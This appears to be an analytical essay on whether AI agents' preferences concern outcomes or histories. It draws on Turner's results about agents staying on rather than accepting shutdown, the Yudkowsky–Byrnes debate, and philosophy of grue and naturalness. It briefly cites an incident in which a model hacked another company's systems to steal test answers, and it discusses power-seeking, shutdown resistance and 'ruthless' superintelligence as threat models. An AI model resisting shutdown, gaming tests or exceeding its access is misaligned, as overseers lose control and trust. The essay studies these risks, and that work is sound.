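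Real records fall somewhere in between, because an agent can alter them but gives up something to do so. Suppose each lie gains the agent 1 unit of value, editing the ledger loses it 100, and a clean ledger is worth more to it than all the lies put together. The agent will be honest if it expects 50 opportunities to lie and dishonest if it expects 500. An observer could find out what the agent cares about by waiting until it has lied and then letting it edit the ledger in private for a small fee. An agent that cares about the ledger would pay, while one that cares about not having lied would gain nothing by paying, provided it knows nobody else will ever read the entry.

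### Staying on to keep options open

The original reason for asking whether an agent's preferences concern states was to predict whether it would gather resources and resist shutdown. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, studied this by asking what most utility functions would lead an agent to do. He proved that if an agent cares enough about the distant future, the optimal policies for most rewards over states steer it toward situations from which it can reach more final outcomes. He found that this tendency disappears for utilities over histories of actions and observations.

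For example, a robot makes seven moves. On the first, it either switches itself off or stays on. If it stays on, its other six moves are left-or-right commands that take it to one of 64 rooms. If it switches off, it still chooses the commands, as Turner's setting requires, but they have no effect.

Suppose each final state has a random value, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the 65 final states is equally likely to be the best, so the robot stays on with probability 64/65. If each complete history has a random value instead, the robot is as likely to switch itself off as to stay on, because it is off in 64 of the histories and on in the other 64.

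A limit on memory gives results between these two. A memory that keeps only the most recent commands can distinguish several ways of being off, but it adds no distinctions within a room, because only one sequence of commands leads to each room.

| Commands remembered | Memory states | Chance that the robot stays on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 98.5% |
| The last one | 2 | 97.0% |
| The last three | 8 | 88.9% |
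| All six | 64 | 50% |

For typical preferences in this example, the prediction still holds if the number of memory states is small compared with the number of outcomes the robot can reach by staying on, which counts in favor of the limit.

However, a preference can depend on the whole past without weakening the prediction. If the robot's utility depends on the sequence of base states but not on its commands, there is only one history in which it is off, and it stays on 98.5 percent of the time. The tendency to stay on disappears only when its utility depends on commands that do nothing.

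A typical preference may also be a poor guide to a particular agent. Turner acknowledged that twitching or doing nothing is optimal for some reward functions, and that people may object that designers don't choose rewards at random. He thinks we can still learn a lot from the results about the underlying pressures. In a separate formal model, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares assumed that extra resources would let the agent achieve strictly higher utility, and concluded that it would then take them. This assumption holds for the robot that has to phone 20 people, which could use a second phone and has a reason to stay on until evening, but not for the twitching robot. The limit on memory would suggest the opposite prediction for each robot.

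Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, doubts that the broader thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means has ever been defined clearly enough to make meaningful predictions. The example of the robot with seven moves yields definite numbers only because it specifies every outcome and how the values are distributed. Nobody can specify these for a real AI agent, so Arepo's complaint is reasonable when people apply the thesis to one.

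### Whether training removes circular preferences

In 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing on coherence Shah had criticized, replied under Shah's post that the objection about histories rests on a misunderstanding of how the argument works in practice. An AI could in principle prefer a history full of circular trades, but he thought training would eliminate such preferences, because reinforcement learning usually grades later outcomes and so would penalize strategies that run in circles. He argued that evolution does the same to animals, which is why they mostly behave as if they had ranked their desires. He also cited the incident that Willison described in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), in which a model broke into another company's systems to steal the answers to a test.

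Byrnes replied that the argument for danger has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, for some reason the argument has to supply. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek power and resources. Shah's point was that the second part isn't enough. Byrnes accepted that training on outcomes is a legitimate reason to believe the first part, and noted that developers already train AI systems this way. He complained that Yudkowsky's earlier writing had tended to assume the first part without arguing for it.

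If developers grade the fruit trader on its final wealth, ten trips around the circle leave it 30 cents behind a trader that keeps its apple. Training will then favor the trader that keeps its apple, even though a utility function exists for which the circles are optimal. If developers instead reward each swap, training will produce the circular trader. So Yudkowsky is right that the mere possibility of circular preferences is no reason to expect them, and Byrnes is right that the conclusion depends on what the developers choose to grade.

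Grading outcomes also removes wasteful behavior but not memory. The circular trader does badly even though its memory size is 1, and the robot with 20 promises could do well in training if the people it phones give it good grades. A preference about the past could also survive training if it doesn't lower the agent's grades, such as a preference for never lying in an environment where lies bring no advantage.

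Part of the disagreement was about words. Another commenter objected that the term "coherence arguments" had always broadly included arguments like Yudkowsky's. Byrnes answered that a forecast of how developers will train AI is a different kind of claim from a theorem about agents that already care about outcomes. He described a pretend stock market for high school students who care only about making prices show their favorite numbers, not about winning. Such a market would be full of easy profits that nobody takes. The commenter replied that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the trading to people with coherent strategies. That reply works if running out of money removes a student from the market, so it is also an argument about selection.

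AI Impacts argued in 2021 that an agent faces some pressure toward coherence even without outside selection, because its internal preferences can conflict while its behavior looks consistent. In one example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then saves $1 by accepting a deal that covers only the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership without the morning classes. Some utility function fits this sequence, but if the assistant wants the user to have more money and a better membership, it has a reason to change. It would probably settle on a consistent price for morning classes rather than develop a taste for that exact series of purchases.

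This supports Yudkowsky's expectation that agents rarely end up like the twitching robot, but it applies only to agents that already have such preferences and some means of revising them. AI Impacts admitted that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and people are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

Byrnes expects powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes, though he doesn't think anyone can prove it. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he imagines sealing AI systems in a box and opening it much later to find the kind of open-ended intellectual progress that human civilization made over centuries. He argues that what the systems had learned from human text would gradually lose its influence, until only what achieved results shaped their behavior. Ruthless agents would then have to be present at the start or emerge along the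 way. This thought experiment rests on the assumption that nothing in the box keeps selecting for how the agents get their results. A rule that discarded any agent caught cheating, for example, could allow preferences about the past to survive too.

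## Whether the degree of history dependence is a fact about the agent

Measuring an agent's memory size requires first choosing a base state. If a different choice would change the number, or change which of two agents has the larger memory, the number may reflect the observer's vocabulary as much as it reflects the agent.

### Two buttons

A room contains a red button and a blue button, and an agent can press them as often as it likes until evening. A "red" agent cares only about whether it has pressed the red button at least once, and a "blue" agent cares only about whether it has pressed the blue one. A "detailed" agent assigns a different utility to each of the four combinations: neither button, red only, blue only, and both.

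| What the base state records | Memory size, red agent | Memory size, blue agent | Memory size, detailed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither button | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Whether the agent has pressed red | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Whether the agent has pressed blue | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the base state records red presses, the blue agent seems to depend more on the past, and if it records blue presses, the order reverses. Two observers of the same agents could therefore disagree about which one depends more on its history, and both be right, if they use different base states.

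Physical traces don't settle the matter. Suppose the red button stays down after a press and the blue one springs back. A photograph of the room would then show whether the agent has pressed red, so including this in the base state seems like plain description. But pressing the blue button may leave a fingerprint on it, and a base state detailed enough to include fingerprints would record blue presses too.

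The observers do agree about which histories each agent treats alike. The red agent is indifferent between any two histories that match on whether it pressed red, and adding a variable to the base state doesn't change this. Memory size is a count of the distinctions the agent makes between histories beyond those the base state already provides, so it is a fact about the agent and the base state together.

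### How far the number can move

A change of base state can't move the memory size arbitrarily far. Suppose an observer adds a record with *L* possible values to the base state, and a fixed rule updates the record using only its last value, the old base state and the latest event. The memory size then can't rise, and it can fall by at most a factor of *L*:

1. Any memory that worked before still works, because it can ignore the new record. So the memory size can't rise.
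2. Suppose *k* memory states are enough once the record is in the base state. Without the record there, one memory could hold both the record and those *k* states, using at most *k* · *L* memory states. So the original memory size was at most *k* · *L*, and *k* is at least the original size divided by *L*.

For example, an agent that must visit ten rooms in any order needs 1,024 memory states, counting the finished state. If the base state records which of the first five rooms the agent has visited, that record has 32 values and the agent needs only 32 memory states, which is the largest drop the bound allows.

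In the bound, *L* has to count the states of the mechanism that keeps the record, not just the values the record displays, even if someone could work out the record from the history. Suppose a lamp is lit whenever the agent has pressed both buttons or neither, and the agent wants it lit in the evening. This preference needs four memory states if the base state leaves out the lamp, but only one if the base state includes it, because the final state then shows whether the lamp is lit. A record with two values has reduced the memory size by a factor of four. The lamp's last value isn't enough to determine its next one, since pressing red changes the lamp only if the agent hasn't pressed red before, so the wiring behind it needs four states.

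The bound also limits when a change of base state can reverse the order of two preferences ranked by memory size. If an observer removes a record with *L* values from the base state and adds one with *M* values, the ratio between the two memory sizes changes by at most a factor of *L* · *M*. In the two-button example, it changes by the full factor of 4, from 2 to one half. The preference for visiting ten rooms needs 512 times as many memory states as the preference for having pressed red, so such a swap can reverse their order only if *L* · *M* is more than 512.

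### Description length and the invariance theorem

For description length, the corresponding bound depends on the length of the record's update rule rather than the number of values the record can take. Adding a record shortens the joint description of memory and utility by at most the length of that rule plus a few bits, because the original description could have included the rule.

The two measures are therefore sensitive to different records. The deviation flag has two values and an update rule of about 2,000 bits. For a policy that needs no other memory, putting the flag in the base state can at most halve the memory size, from 2 to 1, but it can cut the description length by about 2,000 bits. Putting a counter modulo 1,024 in the base state can divide the memory size by 1,024, but it hardly changes the description length because the counter's update rule takes only one line.

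Description length also depends on the language, even when the base state stays the same. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a constant *c* such that, for every object *x*,

|*K*_A(*x*) − *K*_B(*x*)| ≤ *c*.

This is because one can write an interpreter for B in language A. Putting the interpreter in front of any program in B gives a program in A that prints the same object. The shortest description in A is therefore longer than the shortest one in B by at most the length of the interpreter. An interpreter for A written in B gives the limit in the other direction.

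The constant is the same for every object, so it hardly matters for very long descriptions, but a limit on preferences is a limit on short ones. If the interpreter takes 100,000 bits, the theorem allows a preference to take 50 bits in one language and 100,050 in the other, so a limit of 1,000 bits could admit the preference in the first language and exclude it in the second. In the five-step example, a plain list of the agent's actions takes only 62 bits, far less than any realistic interpreter, so the theorem provides no useful constraint there.

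Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that the constant bounding the difference between description lengths in two languages can be arbitrarily large. Choosing a language to suit a favored explanation moves the complexity into the language's interpreter, which a limit on description length doesn't count. They call defining a reasonable language a long-standing open problem.

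### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman found the same difficulty in ordinary words. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, he called a thing "grue" if it is examined before a certain future time *t* and is green, or is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims make different predictions about emeralds first examined after *t*.

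Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is artificial, because which words need a date depends on the vocabulary one starts with. He introduced a second word, "bleen", which swaps the two colors. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, and no test of grammar or meaning can pick out the right one.

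How complicated a robot's rule is can depend on the words used to describe it. A robot that paints tiles green until noon and blue afterwards seems to follow a more complicated rule than one that always paints them green. But if "grue" means green before noon and blue after it, and "bleen" means blue before noon and green after it, the first robot paints every tile grue. The second robot then has the more complicated rule, because it paints tiles grue until noon and bleen afterwards.

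The lamp in the room with two buttons is a similar case. An observer whose basic terms are red presses and the lamp can define "has pressed blue" as "has pressed red and the lamp is lit, or hasn't pressed red and the lamp is unlit". To this observer, the blue agent has the contrived preference.

### Fixing the base state in advance

Goodman's own solution was to look at past usage. People have relied on "green" in far more predictions than "grue", so "green" is better entrenched. When two hypotheses have the same record of success, he favored the one with the better entrenched words. An observer of an AI agent could similarly commit, before the test, to the variables people already use for that kind of environment, such as positions, objects and whether a door is open.

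This is enough to make a claim testable, because an observer who has committed to a base state can't defend the claim by adding the deviation flag after seeing the behavior. But entrenchment gives no basis for choosing between the two buttons, since "has pressed red" and "has pressed blue" are equally ordinary phrases. Two laboratories with different conventions could still rank the same agents in opposite orders. Entrenchment also reflects what people have found worth describing, and an AI agent might respond to features that nobody has named.

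A convention makes the result reproducible, but the result still depends on the convention as well as the agent. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler conceded a similar limitation, that one can't tell from choices alone how to describe the options.

### Comparisons that survive a change of base state

Another response is to rely only on comparisons that come out the same for every reasonable base state. Some comparisons hold for every base state, reasonable or not. In the table, for example, the detailed agent's memory size is never smaller than the red agent's. This is because we can infer from the detailed agent's utility whether it has pressed red, so any memory that makes the detailed preference state-based also makes the red preference state-based.

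But few pairs of preferences are related in this way, and even those that are can tie. If the base state records both buttons, both memory sizes are 1. To conclude that the detailed agent depends *more* on its history, the observer must exclude base states that record too much, such as a complete diary. Haskell's result has the same limitation, since his canonical state makes the fewest distinctions only for a given physical state.

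The bound on ratios lets us rank some other pairs. Suppose everyone agrees that reasonable base states differ only by swapping one record of up to 8 values for another. Then a preference that needs more than 64 times as many memory states as another under one of these base states needs more under all of them. The red and blue agents remain unranked, which seems right because they differ only in which button they care about.

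This is the best defense that doesn't require a theory of which descriptions are correct. It doesn't provide a complete ranking, but its comparisons don't depend on the observer's choices within the agreed range. It still needs a basis for agreeing on that range.

### Natural properties

Some philosophers think certain descriptions of the world are objectively better than others. David Lewis argued for this in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), partly to explain laws of nature. In his view, the laws are the regularities in the true system that best balances simplicity and informativeness. He saw that any system could be stated simply if any vocabulary were allowed. For any system, one can define a predicate *F* that applies to everything in exactly those possible worlds where the system is true. The single axiom "everything is *F*" then has the same content as the whole system.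 Including the deviation flag in the base state shortens a description in the same way, because "the flag is 1" stands in for 2,000 bits of policy.

Lewis's remedy was to require that the basic words refer only to perfectly natural properties, those that reflect objective similarities between things. He also used naturalness to interpret minds. Weatherson describes the problem in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*. Each world where all emeralds are green can be paired with a similar world where they are all grue, chosen so that the agent has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. If the paired worlds are swapped throughout both the agent's beliefs and its values, the new beliefs and values justify its behavior exactly as well as the old ones did.

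Behavior and evidence therefore can't show that the agent believes emeralds are green rather than grue. Lewis added a principle of charity, which is to attribute the attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived the agent's life. Since it is more reasonable to expect unseen emeralds to be green than grue, the principle rules out the swapped interpretation.

Naturalness excludes the most contrived base states, but it has two problems as a way of determining memory size. Pressing a red button is no more natural than pressing a blue one, so the original reversal remains. Lewis also thought fundamental physics was the best guide to the perfectly natural properties, as *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* explains. Taken literally, this means the base state would describe every particle, including the traces of everything the agent had done. Every preference would then need only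 one memory state, and the limit on memory would again rule out no preferences.

An observer could use less natural properties, such as being a button, but then has to say which ones are natural enough. Lewis ranked one property as more natural than another if it has a shorter and less complex definition in perfectly natural terms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*. The length of a definition is itself a description length, so this ranking brings back the question of which language to use. The entry's notes, *Notes to Natural Properties*, acknowledge that the ranking may depend on which ways of building complex definitions one allows.

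Weatherson argues that there are two kinds of naturalness. One matters for laws and objective similarity, and the other for which generalizations it is reasonable to make from experience. Colors, for example, are easy to generalize about but have no central role in the laws of physics. Weatherson thinks the second kind is the one that helps to interpret minds. It also suits base states better, since it could favor buttons over particles. But Weatherson allows that it may depend on how people actually generalize, in which case the appeal to naturalness leads back to Goodman's entrenched words.

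### Justification relative to a class

Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, defends a preference for simplicity while accepting that the simplicity of an individual hypothesis depends on the language used to describe it. The simplicity of a class of hypotheses, measured by VC dimension, is more robust because it depends only on which combinations of answers the class can fit, not on how the hypotheses are written.

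The argument goes from means to ends. A learner wants to find a hypothesis whose error rate is within *ε* of the best in the class, with probability at least 1 − *δ*. If the VC dimension is *d*, the number of observations this requires is, up to constant factors,

(*d* + log(1/*δ*)) / *ε*².

If the VC dimension *d* is infinite, no number of observations is enough to guarantee success. Someone who wants the guarantee therefore has a reason to choose a class with a small *d*, as far as their prior knowledge allows. Success here means finding a hypothesis close to the best one in the class, even if every hypothesis in the class is bad. Sterkenburg adds that prior knowledge has to limit the preference for simplicity, because otherwise the best choice would always be a class containing one hypothesis, which leaves nothing to learn.

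The argument supports limiting memory, since a limit keeps the VC dimension finite, but it doesn't support one base state over another. Suppose each agent either rings a bell in the evening or doesn't, after pressing neither button, red only, blue only or both. There are 16 possible rules for ringing across these four situations. Four of them depend only on red and four depend only on blue. Both classes have a VC dimension of 2, so they are equally simple, and observing the agent in any three of the situations could refute either one.

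The agent's behavior can still favor one class. If the agent rings the bell exactly when it has pressed red, its behavior fits the class based on red and refutes the class based on blue. This shows which distinctions the agent makes, which the two observers never disputed. It doesn't show whether having pressed red belongs in the base state or in the memory. Sterkenburg notes that dependence on language returns when one redescribes the cases the hypotheses apply to, and changing the base state has a similar effect.

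He also considers structural risk minimization, a method that ranks several classes in advance and weighs each one's fit against its complexity. An observer could use it to test several base states together, penalizing the larger classes. The observer would still choose the list and its order, but the choice would be explicit, and other people could vary it.

### Goals and ways of pursuing them

Even if everyone agreed on a base state and a language, the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior might not give its real preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann divide an explanation into a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. Any policy is compatible with any reward function, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that policy.

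The agent that always goes straight on in the house with two doors has at least three explanations:

| Explanation | How the agent chooses | Utility of the final outcome | Memory size of the utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | It maximizes utility | 1 after going straight on, 0 after turning | 2 |
| Habit | It goes straight on whatever the utility | 0 always | 1 |
| Perversity | It minimizes utility | −1 after going straight on, 0 after turning | 2 |

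One might expect simplicity to eliminate the odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it doesn't, for any language that can express a few basic operations briefly:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy. Any explanation therefore contains the policy, and can't be much shorter than the shortest description of it.
2. Given the policy, it takes only a few more bits to write down the habit explanation, or one in which the reward simply copies the policy.
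3. These degenerate explanations are therefore within a few bits of the shortest possible.
4. Reversing the sign of the reward, and having the planner reverse it back, also takes only a few bits. So every explanation has an opposite of about the same length.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that an explanation people would find reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of what those people wanted would have to specify the size of this bias and explain why it seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation alone isn't enough, and that an observer also needs normative assumptions about what counts as rational or as a likely goal.

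The limit on memory already includes an assumption of this kind, that the agent strictly prefers what it does. This excludes the habit explanation, in which everything is a tie, and the perverse one, in which the agent does what it likes least. It doesn't exclude a utility that copies the policy, which is how the deviation flag works. If the observer drops the assumption to allow for systematic mistakes, all three explanations are possible again.

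The part of the ambiguity that concerns the sign of the utility does not affect memory size. Reversing the sign turns a goal into its opposite but keeps every distinction between histories. An observer could therefore know how much an agent's preference depends on the past without knowing whether the agent is pursuing the goal or perversely avoiding it.

The habit explanation is more damaging because it moves the dependence on history from the utility function to the planner. Offering the agent a dollar to break the pattern doesn't show whether the pattern is a habit or a preference, since a more elaborate habit would also explain a refusal. Most people would find that habit implausible, but their judgment rests on experience of how agents work, not on simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann's result covers only inference from behavior, so evidence about the mechanism inside an AI agent might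 distinguish a habit from a preference. Someone would first have to establish what each looks like in that mechanism.

### Broome's criterion

John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), limited the splitting of outcomes in a different way. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences form a cycle. The cycle disappears if staying home after turning down Rome and staying home after turning down mountaineering count as different outcomes. Maurice can then rank the outcomes, from best to worst, as home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering.

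To keep transitivity from becoming empty, Broome allows a distinction between two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice therefore cannot distinguish the two ways of staying home merely to make his preferences consistent, but he can if, for example, turning down the mountains would be cowardly and he has reason to mind that.

This criterion handles some of the cases that a limit on memory gets wrong. It is reasonable to care whether one has kept a promise, so the criterion allows the robot that owes phone calls to 20 people to distinguish every combination of kept and broken promises. It is hard to see why anyone should care about departing from an arbitrary table of actions, so the deviation flag fails the criterion even though it needs only two memory states. The criterion also sensibly makes the answer about the buttons depend on what they do. If pressing red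 injured someone, having pressed it can rationally matter the next day.

This approach requires the observer to know what it is rational to care about. People who agree with Hume that any consistent preferences are acceptable will allow every distinction, so the problem of emptiness returns. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends a moderate version of this view against Broome. It argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem already contains everything relevant to the agent, so the theory cannot be used to judge whether that description is legitimate. If so, the dependence on a base state is a feature of decision theory in general, and a limit on memory merely makes it visible.

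Broome's criterion is also unsuitable for predicting the behavior of an unfamiliar agent. An AI system might care whether it has pressed a button an even number of times, for no reason that anyone else would accept. An observer who refused to draw that distinction would see the system's behavior as inconsistent, even though it was predictable. Dreier's question, whether the agent itself was drawing the distinction when it chose, seems more useful here, though it is harder to put to a machine than to a person.

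### A threshold or a degree

Lewis decided that naturalness had to be a matter of degree because the obvious sharp lines are "not in the right places". Counting only the perfectly natural properties excludes almost everything people talk about, and counting every property definable from them in finitely many steps lets in far too much. The obvious limits on memory size have the same problem. Allowing only one memory state excludes an agent that has to deliver a parcel and return home, while allowing any finite number excludes nothing once there is a deadline.

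Any line between state-based and history-based preferences is a choice, since nothing special happens at 100 memory states or any other number in between. But a claim can have empirical content without such a line. An observer can fix a limit of eight memory states before testing without deciding whether eight is few enough for the preference to count as state-based.

A change of base state also affects a degree less than it affects a pass/fail limit. On a logarithmic scale, one memory state is 0 bits and 1,024 memory states are 10 bits. Adding a record with *L* values to the base state lowers the degree by at most log2 *L* bits. For the agent that wants to visit ten rooms, recording visits to five of them in the base state lowers the degree from 10 bits to 5. With a limit of 100 memory states, the same change would turn a fail into a pass, even though the agent had not changed.

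Predictions based on memory size also come in degrees. In the example of the robot with seven moves, the chance that it stays on falls gradually as its memory grows, with no sudden drop that would mark the end of state-based preferences. Someone deciding whether to rely on that prediction for a particular agent will need a cutoff, but the cutoff should depend on how bad a wrong prediction would be.
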